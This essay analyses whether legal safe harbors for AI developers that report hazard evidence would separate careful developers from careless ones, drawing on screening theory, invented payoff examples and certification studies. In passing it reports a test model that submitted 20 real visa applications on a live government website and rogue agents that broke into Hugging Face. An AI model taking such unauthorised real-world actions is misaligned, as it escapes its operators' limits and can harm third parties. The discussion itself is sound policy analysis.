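# Would safe harbors for AI developers that share hazard evidence separate careful developers from careless ones?

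## What is a safe harbor for hazard evidence, and what would screening mean?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that reduces or removes a company's liability or penalties if the company meets stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, describes a common pattern in which authorities reduce or waive a company's penalty, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases, if the company audits itself, promptly discloses the violations it finds, and corrects them. Some researchers and officials would offer AI developers similar legal protection for sharing evidence that their own systems are dangerous. Supporters also hope that careful developers would take the offer and careless ones would turn it down, so that a regulator could tell them apart by who had joined.

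Regulators rely largely on what AI developers tell them, because developers test their own systems and keep the logs of what went wrong. Outsiders see only what a developer chooses to publish and can't see how hard it looked for problems, so a clean test report might come from a safe system or a weak test. For example, two developers might publish identical announcements that they found no sign their model could help a terrorist, even though one paid a team of biologists to spend three months trying to extract such help and the other ran through a list of obvious questions in an afternoon. In what follows, "careful" developers are those that put a lot of real effort into safety and "careless" developers are those that put in little, where outsiders can't observe the effort directly. Real companies fall somewhere in between, and one company may be careful about biology and careless about computer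 security, but this simple division is enough to explain the problem.

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide a novice through obtaining and growing a dangerous pathogen. If nobody has been hurt, whom does the developer have to tell?

In the United States, a developer that gets a worrying test result quite possibly doesn't have to report it to anyone. No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper analysis from November 2026. California and New York have reporting laws, with deadlines of 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*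 (2025). But a worrying test result may not count as an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares California's law with the European Union's AI Act and finds that under both, in most cases, the duty to report begins only once harm has occurred. In California, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

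A developer that wants to report a hazard voluntarily may also have no clear place to send the report. Government and industry have reasonably developed channels for sharing information about cyber threats, but War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, reports that they have no established ones for biological risks. The Federation of American Scientists says that no part of the US government is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse to receive such reports early, and *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) would have Congress give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

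Meanwhile the developer's lawyers can think of several reasons to say nothing. If someone later uses the model to start an outbreak, the report will prove that the developer knew about the problem. A regulator might open an investigation. A leak might frighten customers. The developer takes less risk by patching the problem quietly, and even less by not testing for it next time.

### Hazard evidence

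The test result in this example is hazard evidence, which is what a developer knows about the dangers of its own systems. Hazard evidence also includes incidents, near misses and failed safeguards. Much of it comes from applying the developer's safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Hazard evidence includes much more than records of harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. This was a near miss,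 and a regulator would surely want to hear about it. In other cases, harm may occur where the developer cannot see it. *Designing escalation criteria* points out that if a model helps a user with a weapon, the developer may observe the conversation and never learn what the user did next.

Anthropic itself reported the visa episode to the government, but outsiders cannot count on developers to do so. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that the public learned of the AI break-ins of 2026 only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California officials said the incident fell below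 the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early and fairly full case for sharing this kind of evidence with government in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The ten authors came from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind. They started from a gap in the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, leaving out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses.

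Their proposal sorts what a developer knows by who should receive it. Details of training runs, data and model design would go only to government, since competitors could exploit them. Government, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of risks and harms, along with descriptions of safeguards, including cases where internal procedures failed or nobody followed them. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

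An appendix on biology covers the pathogen case almost exactly. The developer would report whether its model can teach someone to acquire or synthesize a pandemic pathogen, and how much the model adds to what people can do without AI. It would also report the size of the testing team, the testers' skills and the methods they used. These details are the closest thing in the proposal to a measure of how hard the developer looked for hazards.

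Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers might refuse to report because reports could expose trade secrets, damage reputations and leave a company worse off than rivals that kept quiet. Reporting could also increase a company's exposure to lawsuits, and a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. For a voluntary scheme, the proposed remedies include removing developers' names from what competitors see and requiring a deposit, which each developer pays at the start and gets back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. If government legislates, the remedies include liability safe harbors modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it.

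The 2024 paper describes the safe harbor in two sentences. It would cover legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which could mean very little or a great deal. The proposal also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that even when the order was in force, companies never had to run specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. The 2024 paper is therefore best read as an argument for sharing hazard evidence, since it leaves the terms of the legal bargain almost entirely open.

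### What the law could protect against

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case reports its finding, adds a safeguard and releases the model. A year later someone gets around the safeguard and people die. Their families sue the developer, and a state attorney general seeks a fine. The kind of protection the developer received determines what it gained by reporting.

Immunity is the strongest kind. If it covers the harm, the families' suit fails however careless the developer was, and if it extends to public enforcement the fine goes too. But immunity can also cover the act of sharing and nothing else. American law on cybersecurity already contains an example: the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2023) chapter has a section on sharing threat information with the federal government and another with the title "Protection from liability". A company that shares a warning about an attack need not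 fear a suit over the sharing. An AI developer with that sort of immunity would still have to answer for the deaths. (Even these protections are precarious. Nextgov reports that they rest on a stopgap that runs out on 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035.)

Under a rebuttable presumption, the families can still sue, but the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless they prove otherwise. This may not be a large concession, because claimants in an ordinary negligence suit already have to prove carelessness. How much the presumption adds depends on how strong the law requires their proof to be, and a statute that requires unusually clear proof comes close to immunity in practice.

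With reduced penalties, the attorney general collects a smaller fine or none, but victims' families can still sue as before. Reduced penalties are therefore worth little to a developer whose main worry is a mass-casualty lawsuit.

Use protection is narrower still. Nobody can use what the developer reported against it, but they can use evidence they obtain elsewhere. The families could not put the report before the court, though they could still call a former employee to testify or demand the developer's internal emails. How much use protection helps the developer therefore depends on what other evidence exists. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that people harmed by AI systems often struggle to find proof, or even to recognize that an AI system was involved. If the report is the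 only evidence, use protection works much like immunity.

Confidentiality is the weakest protection. The agency keeps the report from the press, the public and competitors, which guards the developer's reputation and trade secrets, but the agency can still act on what it reads.

This ranking is rough. A company about to go public might fear bad publicity more than a fine, and so prefer confidentiality to reduced penalties.

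It also matters whom the law protects. In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, considered liability relief, and accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article citing Bloomberg and an unnamed official, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for twelve months so that AI companies will report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* similarly mentions legal reassurance for critical infrastructure providers, and treats reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item. Protecting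 hacked companies from liability may be good policy, but it would do little to get developers to share what they know about their own systems.

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, uses the same term for a different idea, protection for outside researchers against lawsuits and account suspensions by the developers whose AI systems they test. When NTIA asked the public about AI accountability, few respondents mentioned safe harbors. A number of those who did favored one for researchers, while some doubted that AI companies should have one for harms connected with their systems.

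### Selecting, improving and informing

A program that offers developers legal protection in exchange for hazard evidence might do any of three things. It might select, meaning that careful developers join and careless ones do not. It might improve its members, making them more careful than they were before they joined. Or it might inform the government, giving it evidence it would not otherwise have had.

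A safe harbor could inform the government about hazards, identify careful developers, or make developers safer, and it can do one of these without the others. If every developer joins and reports honestly, the government learns a lot about hazards but can't tell from membership who is careful. If only the most careful developers join, membership identifies them, but the program hasn't made anyone safer. It also misses the hazards at careless companies, which are probably the ones the government most needs to hear about. A program with strict inspections might make all its members safer even if they joined for the publicity.

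Kolt and colleagues give reporting three goals: awareness of risks, better safety practices in the industry, and visibility for policymakers. Separating careful developers from careless ones is not among them, so the claim that a safe harbor would do this needs its own argument.

### Screening and signaling

That argument comes from economics, where the standard problem is that a buyer, insurer or employer cannot see the quality of a product, customer or applicant. Screening means designing an offer that careful developers will accept and careless ones will decline, so that their choices reveal which are which. Insurers screen drivers by offering a cheap policy with a high deductible. Drivers who expect few accidents take it, and those who expect many pay more for fuller cover. In signaling, the informed party moves first. For example, a developer can show that it is careful by voluntarily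 opening its laboratories to outside testers, if a careless developer would not find this worth the burden. A safe harbor is a screening device because the government writes the terms.

Either method can end in separation, where careful and careless developers choose differently, or in pooling, where they choose alike and the choice reveals nothing. Which one results depends on cost. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) models a market in which providers of AI agents claim to be reliable. When the claims cost nothing, unreliable providers make them too, and buyers learn nothing. Separation requires a credential that buyers can verify and that only reliable providers find worth its price.

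Much of what would deter a careless developer from joining a safe harbor is the risk of getting caught. That deterrent depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a developer that joins without meeting the conditions is found out, and on revocation, which is the withdrawal of protection from a developer found to have broken them. Without real checks, a careless developer can take the protection and ignore the conditions. An independent verification organization (IVO), an outside auditor of AI systems whose expertise a government has recognized, could do the checking. The Future Society, a think tank, warned NTIA of a similar abuse it called "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

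A safe harbor may also separate developers only partially. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) presents an abstract model in which someone approves or rejects applicants based on an imperfect test. If the test is very imprecise, the only outcome is pooling, in which no applicants make an effort or win approval. A more precise test makes another outcome possible, in which all the good applicants and some of the bad ones make an effort. If AI developers behave at all like these applicants, a regulator with decent but imperfect checks should expect the safe harbor's members to be more careful than average but still include some careless developers.

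Hazard evidence adds a difficulty because a developer can report only some of it. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which a manager knows which projects are feasible and may reveal only some of them. The manager's superior can judge only the projects that are disclosed. Similarly, a regulator that receives ten test results cannot tell from them whether the developer withheld others.

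No AI developer has yet had to choose whether to join a safe harbor of this kind, so the nearest evidence on who would join comes from voluntary pledges, such as those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A pledge is a public promise that carries no legal benefit, whereas a safe harbor rewards compliance with legal protection. Pledges still show who signs up when signing requires little and brings some good publicity. If careless developers sign pledges, they are unlikely to turn down a safe harbor that adds protection from lawsuits, unless its conditions burden them in ways the pledge did not. If some developers refuse even a pledge, it matters whether they are the careless ones. Pledges cannot show how much a developer would do, or pretend to do, to get legal protection.

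## Which developers gain most from joining a safe harbor?

Protection from lawsuits is worth most to a company that expects to lose some. A careless developer is more likely to cause a disaster, so it has more to gain from this protection than a careful developer does. A safe harbor will therefore attract careful developers and keep careless ones away only if some other feature of the program outweighs this difference.

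### The conditions for separation

A developer will join if it expects to do better inside the program than outside. A careful developer gains relief from liability and any other benefits of membership, such as good publicity and lighter oversight. But taking part honestly requires work, including writing up test results and answering the regulator's questions. If that burden outweighs the benefits, careful developers will stay out and the program won't be able to identify them.

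A careless developer can join by complying, which means doing the safety work it had skipped and then reporting like everyone else, or by pretending, which means filing reports that look much like a careful developer's without doing the work. The safe harbor separates careful developers from careless ones only if careless developers are better off staying out than doing either. Pretending is harder to deter because it takes little effort.

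In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out conditions of this kind for job applicants whose ability an employer can't see. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 is more than 2 − y*. The more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then infer ability from education, even if education doesn't make anyone more productive.

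This works only because education is less of a burden for abler workers. Spence pointed out that if it were equally burdensome for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and a diploma would carry no information. He also noted that raising y*, the level of education employers look for, within the range that separates the two groups hurts the abler workers and doesn't affect the others. A regulator whose conditions already deter careless developers learns nothing more by making those conditions more burdensome.

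Paperwork probably doesn't meet Spence's requirement, but real safety work probably does, because a careful developer has already done most of it and a careless one would have to start from scratch.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster for which it would pay $400 million, so its expected liability is $4 million. A careless developer has a 5% chance, so its expected liability is $20 million. Joining the safe harbor halves a developer's expected liability and brings it a better reputation and lighter oversight, together worth $10 million. Honest participation costs $5 million, while filing convincing paperwork costs $2 million. The careless developer would have to spend $40 million on safety work to become careful.

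| | Careful developer | Careless developer that pretends | Careless developer that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in expected liability | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Reputation and lighter oversight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of taking part | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Safety work | already done | none | −40 |
| Net gain from joining | 7 | 18 | −17 |

The 18 in the last column is the total fall in the careless developer's expected liability. Safety work cuts that liability from 20 to 4, and joining halves the 4 to 2. Complying still leaves the developer 17 worse off than staying out. Carelessness also makes commercial sense without the program, since safety work would cost the developer 40 and save it 16.

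Two of the three conditions hold, since the careful developer wants to join and the careless one doesn't want to comply. But if nobody checks, a careless developer that pretends to comply gains the most from this safe harbor, more than twice as much as the careful one. Most of that difference comes from the liability relief, which is worth five times as much to the careless developer. The careless developer also pays less to take part, the opposite of Spence's requirement that the careful one pay less.

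If a regulator responded by asking for more documents, it could easily make things worse. If honest participation cost 13 instead of 5, while faking it still cost 2, the careful developer would lose 1 by joining and would leave, and the pretender would still gain 18. Only demands that are harder to fake than to meet honestly will help, and faking may be getting easier, especially for AI developers, who should have no trouble generating a plausible safety report. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who can use AI to produce evidence of their quality. Over some range, the weaker candidates use AI while the stronger ones still work by hand, which shrinks the stronger ones' cost advantage and can lead to pooling.

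### Catching pretenders

Now suppose that the regulator catches a pretender with probability p, takes away both benefits and imposes a fine F. The pretender keeps its 20 in benefits with probability 1 − p, pays 2 for paperwork in any case, and pays F with probability p. Pretending stops paying when

(1 − p) × 20 − 2 − pF < 0.

With a detection probability of 0.1, the fine must exceed 160. With a detection probability of 0.5, a fine just above 16 is enough. If there is no fine at all and the developer simply loses its benefits, the regulator has to catch more than nine pretenders in ten. (The formula also assumes that it catches them early, before they have enjoyed the benefits for long.)

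At the other end, as p approaches zero, the necessary fine grows without limit. Existing voluntary commitments seem to have a p close to zero. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the White House and Seoul commitments and three companies' own safety policies, and finds that their only form of accountability is self-reporting without external verification. The 2026 White House accord sets no penalties, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A safe harbor that copied these arrangements and added liability relief would greatly benefit careless developers.

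Permanent expulsion without a fine wouldn't deter the careless developer in the example. Honest membership costs it 17, so it has no profit to lose. Expelling it only puts it back where it would have been if it had never joined, so it may as well pretend until somebody notices. To deter it, the regulator has to leave it worse off than a developer that stayed out. Public disgrace might do this as well as a fine does, and would count towards F. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a broker for cooperation deals between AI labs, argues that labs will behave honestly because cheating would risk exclusion from profitable deals later. That's plausible only for labs that profit from honest deals.

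To deter a developer, a fine also has to be one it can pay. A start-up with 50 in the bank won't fear a fine of 160 much more than a fine of 50. But it may not care much about liability relief either, since cutting damages from 400 to 200 saves it nothing if either amount would bankrupt it, so it would join for the publicity.

Better detection burdens the careful developer, which has to undergo the checks and may lose its protection if the regulator makes a mistake. The regulator can improve detection only as long as these burdens don't outweigh the developer's gain of 7 from joining.

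### Offering less relief

Insurers that sort drivers by deductible face a version of this problem, since high-risk drivers want more cover. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) shows that this sorting leaves only the low-risk drivers worse off, because they can't buy the full cover they want at a fair price for their own risk. The high-risk drivers are no better off than they would be if the low-risk ones didn't exist.

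A safe harbor should therefore offer little of what careless developers value most. The figures below are from the invented example and cover different amounts of liability relief.

| Liability relief | Careful developer's gain | Pretender's gain if unchecked | Fine needed if p is 0.1 | Fine needed if p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 70 | 6 |
| Half | 7 | 18 | 160 | 16 |
| Full | 9 | 28 | 250 | 26 |

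Going from half relief to full relief gives the careful developer another 2 and the pretender another 10. On these numbers, a regulator interested only in screening would offer no liability relief. The careful developer would still join for the other benefits, and the fine needed to deter pretenders would fall by more than half. Supporters of liability relief could rightly reply that this result depends entirely on the invented value of 10 for reputation and lighter oversight. If those benefits were worth only 4, the careful developer would need the relief to make joining worthwhile, and the regulator would have to accept that the relief also makes joining more attractive to pretenders.

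The regulator has a harder job than an insurer. A high-risk driver who wants more cover has to pay for it, but a safe harbor normally gives every member the same relief and charges nothing extra to those who value it most.

Competing offers could also keep a safe harbor from separating careful developers from careless ones. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that what can be inferred from a customer's choice depends on what else is for sale, and that some markets have no stable set of contracts because a rival can always disrupt it by offering a new one. If a state offered an easier safe harbor than the federal government, joining the federal one would mean something different than before, and its designers might have no control over that change. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later studied a version of the problem in which customers and firms decide what to disclose about their contracts. In that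 version a stable outcome always exists, but low-risk and high-risk customers buy the same basic policy, and the high-risk ones secretly buy more coverage elsewhere. An AI developer that could buy extra protection from a private insurer without telling the regulator could similarly get around a safe harbor's deliberate limits on protection.

### What joining reveals

Even if some careless developers join a safe harbor, a regulator might still learn something from a developer's membership. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much. The probability that a member is careful is the number of careful members divided by the total number of members.

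In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 are careful, and all 50 join the safe harbor. If 80% of the careless developers also join, there are 90 members, and the probability that a member is careful is 50/90, or 56%. The regulator would have estimated 50% without knowing whether a developer had joined, so it learns almost nothing from membership. If only 10% of the careless developers join, there are 55 members, and the probability rises to 91%.

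The starting proportion of careful developers also matters. If only 20 of the 100 developers are careful, the same two cases give 24% and 71%. A regulator that doesn't know how common carelessness is can't say how much trust a member deserves, even if it knows how well the screening works.

In all these cases, staying out is more informative than joining, because only careless developers stay out. But this assumes that every careful developer joins. If only 80% of careful developers join, perhaps because the rest fear losing the protection unfairly, and 80% of careless ones also join, membership doesn't distinguish the two groups. If careful developers join less often than careless ones, membership becomes evidence of carelessness.

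This has happened to a certification program on the internet. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied about half a million websites, some of which displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites' privacy practices. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that ran automated tests: it gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. By this measure, 94.6% of sites with the seal were trustworthy, against 97.5% of those without it, so a certified site was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

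Edelman's finding is that operators of sites with objectionable practices were keener to get TRUSTe's seal, or found it easier to get, and rarely lost it afterwards. He cites a count of two revocations in ten years. The finding doesn't show that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules more often than other sites did, because SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match those rules, which put no limit on how much email a site could send. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

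A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It relied less on what applicants wrote about themselves and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed the tests, a lower rate than for uncertified sites, although the numbers are too small for much confidence. The program processed applications slowly, built up a backlog, and later closed to new applicants. Checking applicants seems to have kept out the bad ones but also kept the program small.

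TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed Edelman's test, while 3.4% of its 1,554 members did in January 2006. He judged earlier members by their later behavior, so the early figures are approximate. Edelman argues that respectable companies founded the program to head off regulation, and less respectable ones then benefited from their reputation while consumers were slow to notice. The membership of an AI safe harbor founded by the industry's most careful developers could worsen in the same way.

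The 10 for reputation in the invented example should also fall if customers work out that half the members are careless, because membership will impress them less. Joining would then be less attractive to pretenders, but also to careful developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes a similar cycle. When good journalists investigate AI products, safe products win. Users then come to trust everything and stop paying attention to the journalists, and unsafe products return.

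### Formal models of AI safety commitments

The closest thing to a formal theory of who would join is game theory that models AI development as a race. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Safety precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When the risk of disaster is high, developers take precautions voluntarily. When it is low, they skip precautions and are jointly better off for it. In between, they skip precautions even though they would be better off if both took them. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the model's formulas give a middle range of 33% to 78% risk of disaster.

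Before the race, the two developers can commit to acting safely, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A sanction can then slow down a developer that commits and cuts corners, but not one that never committed. One strategy, the pretender's, is to commit and then ignore the commitment. The simulation tested which strategies take over in a population of developers that copy whichever ones do well.

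In the lower part of the middle zone, the winning strategy was to commit, keep the promise and punish partners that broke theirs. This result favors voluntary schemes, but some pretenders survived when punishment was inefficient. At higher levels of risk, the dominant strategy was to act safely without committing, presumably because committing lowers a developer's payoff and these developers were going to be safe anyway. In that part of the model, a regulator that took membership as a sign of care would mistake careful developers for careless ones.

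Han and colleagues favor voluntary commitments for a different reason, namely that such commitments avoid punishing risk-taking where the risk is low. A regulator that sanctions every shortcut needs to know how dangerous the technology is, and early on it won't. If sanctions apply only to developers that made a promise, the others remain free to experiment. This is a reasonable point about innovation, but I wouldn't rely on it for a liability rule, because the model's definition of the collective good does not include victims.

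 Society's interest there is simply the sum of the companies' payoffs, and the people a disaster would hurt don't come into it.

In that model, sanctions follow every violation. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a detection probability to the same race. AI companies must hire private regulators, some of which invest in finding unsafe behavior while others catch nothing. Some companies act safely only when they see that they have a good regulator, and if the good regulators detect enough, the whole market can switch from unsafe to safe. This isn't screening, because every company has to take part, but it does support the idea that p matters a great deal. It also suggests that a developer's carelessness may be a response to p as much as a fixed trait.

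In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) come closest to the conditions for separation derived above. They ask when a regulator can set terms on which every compliant AI provider expects to profit from entering a market and no non-compliant provider does. They conclude that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Otherwise, providers could mix non-compliant models to pass as compliant.

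Suppose a rule allows at most 3 harmful answers per 100 questions about biology and at most 3 per 100 about hacking. One model gives 4 harmful answers on biology and none on hacking, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that tosses a coin to choose which model answers each question will average 2 harmful answers on each subject and pass, without having made either model safer. If the regulator rejects everything that looks like such a mix, it will also reject an honest developer whose single model gives 2 harmful answers on each subject. Singh and colleagues conclude that a checklist of several requirements will typically have this flaw even if each requirement would work alone.

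### Complications

Developers are careful about some hazards and careless about others. Spence similarly observed that a signal can be informative about one of a worker's abilities and useless for another. A company with an excellent biology team and poor computer security might honestly join a safe harbor because of its biology team and get protection for its poor security. Separate membership for each hazard would be more informative but require more checks.

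Some careless developers are also more dangerous than others. In the invented example, a fine of just over 16 deters the careless developer when p is 0.5. A worse developer, with a 10% chance of paying 400, has an expected liability of 40 and gains 20 from halving it, so deterring it takes a fine above 26. A regulator that sets its fine to deter the typical careless developer will therefore let in the most dangerous ones. A careful developer with a vast number of users may also have a larger expected liability than a careless one with few, so a strong interest in legal protection may reflect only a developer's size.

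Spence assumed that there are many job applicants and that each enters the market too rarely to build a reputation. There are few leading AI developers, and regulators deal with them repeatedly. With eight companies, a regulator would probably do better to study each one's record than to estimate what the average safe harbor member is like.

When there are few developers, each one's decision also affects the others. If seven of the eight have joined, the last one looks suspicious. If that suspicion lowers its payoff from staying out by 5, from 0 to −5, the fine needed to keep a pretender out rises from 160 to 210 if p is 0.1, and from 16 to 26 if p is 0.5. So a safe harbor that separates developers well gives careless ones an extra reason to pretend, because staying out reveals that they are careless.

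Rivalry can also change how careful a developer is, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In one pattern it studies, the leader pauses once it is far enough beyond what safety research can handle, while the firm behind always races. A developer that was careful when it joined a safe harbor might therefore stop being careful after losing its lead, so the regulator would have to keep checking members to keep the membership up to date.

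Finally, a safe harbor might turn careless developers into careful ones. Suppose the safety work costs a careless developer 20 instead of 40. Outside the program it won't do the work, because it would spend 20 to save 16. Inside, if it complies honestly, it gains 18 from lower liability and 10 from other benefits, minus 5 for taking part and 20 for safety work, which leaves a gain of 3. If checks and fines make pretending to comply worth less than that, it will join and do the work. Every developer with costs like these might join, and membership would then no longer show who had been careful beforehand, though a regulator seems to have little reason to mind.

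TRUSTe (2006) responded to Edelman's findings partly by claiming that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true along with Edelman's figures, because a program can improve its members and still attract worse ones than average. Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with the same sites before certification.

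This analysis assumes that a developer knows how dangerous its systems are. Rothschild and Stiglitz called the same assumption about insurance customers a bald one, and it is harder to justify here, because a developer that doesn't test its models may believe that its risk is 1% when it is 5%. It would then value the liability relief at 2 instead of 10. If p were 0.1, a fine above 88 would deter it from pretending, but only a fine above 160 would deter a developer that knew its true risk. The careless developers most tempted to pretend are therefore the ones with some idea of how dangerous their systems are.

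## Does legal protection make developers look for hazards and report the serious ones?

A developer that has never tested its model for a hazard can truthfully tell a regulator that it knows of none. So the government might learn little even from a safe harbor that attracted only careful developers, if they avoided tests that could reveal a serious hazard or reported only minor problems.

### What silence means

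Bad news sometimes comes out even when no law requires it. Suppose everyone knows that five developers have tested their models, and that each can prove any result it publishes. The results, measured as expected harm from each model, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five stay silent, customers will assume each model has the average expected harm, 3, so the developers at 1 and 2 do better by publishing. The average among the silent ones then rises to 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too. The developer at 4 follows, and customers can work out that the one still silent has the most dangerous model.

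Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, credit this "unraveling" argument to a 1981 paper by the economist Sanford Grossman and explain why it fails when a company may not have looked for hazards. If we add five developers that haven't tested their models, and their average expected harm is also 3, the developers at 1, 2 and 3 still publish. But the silent group now consists of the developers at 4 and 5 and the five that haven't tested, and its average expected harm is about 3.4. The developers at 4 and 5 look safer if they keep quiet, because outsiders can't distinguish them from the developers that haven't tested.

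The five untested developers lose a little from this, because customers think their models are worse than they are. They would like to prove that they don't know how hazardous their models are. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, since a private auditor can't establish that a company lacks a piece of information. A government has a better chance, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

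Outsiders can't see how hard an AI developer looked for hazards, so its silence is only weak evidence that it found one. If a regulator could establish that every developer had run a particular test, silence about the result would be more suspicious.

### Why a duty to report can reduce testing

Requiring developers to report bad results would stop them from staying silent about those results, but it could also discourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can pay to learn how much harm its product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which makes the test fairly attractive. A duty to disclose makes the test less attractive because the company has to publish bad results too. It also makes skipping the test more appealing, because customers know that a silent company can't be hiding anything and so assume its product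 has average risk. Fewer companies therefore pay for the test.

Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that settles which. In their model, voluntary disclosure helps because more companies test, some discover that their products are safer than average, and customers who would have stayed away buy them. But a government that wants hazard evidence mostly wants the bad news, which companies in the model never volunteer. Their result is therefore a weaker argument for leaving hazard reporting voluntary than for combining a duty to report with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this.

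Their results also depend on liability. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, its customers don't need to know the risk, because the company will compensate them either way. The two disclosure rules then have the same effect. This probably doesn't help much with AI disasters, because the victims of an engineered outbreak needn't be the developer's customers, and their losses could easily exceed everything the developer owns.

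### Liability for what a test finds

A developer might also avoid testing because it expects to be penalized for what it finds, even if it has no duty to disclose it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyze this problem for companies that pollute. In their best-known example, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, carried out a costly environmental review and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although the regulator would never have known about the violation without the review.

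In this model, a company has to investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the problem through documents, subpoenaed employees or whistleblowers. Suppose that a hazard does 30 of harm and would cost 20 to fix. The regulator has a 30% chance of catching a company that has investigated and a 15% chance of catching one that hasn't. It sets the fine at 100, so a company that knows about the hazard expects to pay 30 if it does nothing and prefers to spend 20 on the fix. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 15, and would rather risk that than pay for an investigation that will lead it to spend 20. A fine that gives companies the right incentive to fix known hazards therefore gives them too little incentive to look for unknown ones.

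An invented example in millions of dollars shows what legal protection might do about this. A test costs an AI developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard in a model that is already in use. Fixing the hazard is worth 10 to the developer. But knowing about it adds 20 to the developer's expected liability, because people already harmed could use the test report to prove their case. The developer's expected gain from testing is

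−1 + 0.2 × (10 − 20) = −3.

It does better by not testing. If a safe harbor removes the extra 20, the gain is

−1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1,

and the developer runs the test. The safe harbor doesn't have to remove all of the extra liability, since testing pays as soon as the 20 falls below 5.

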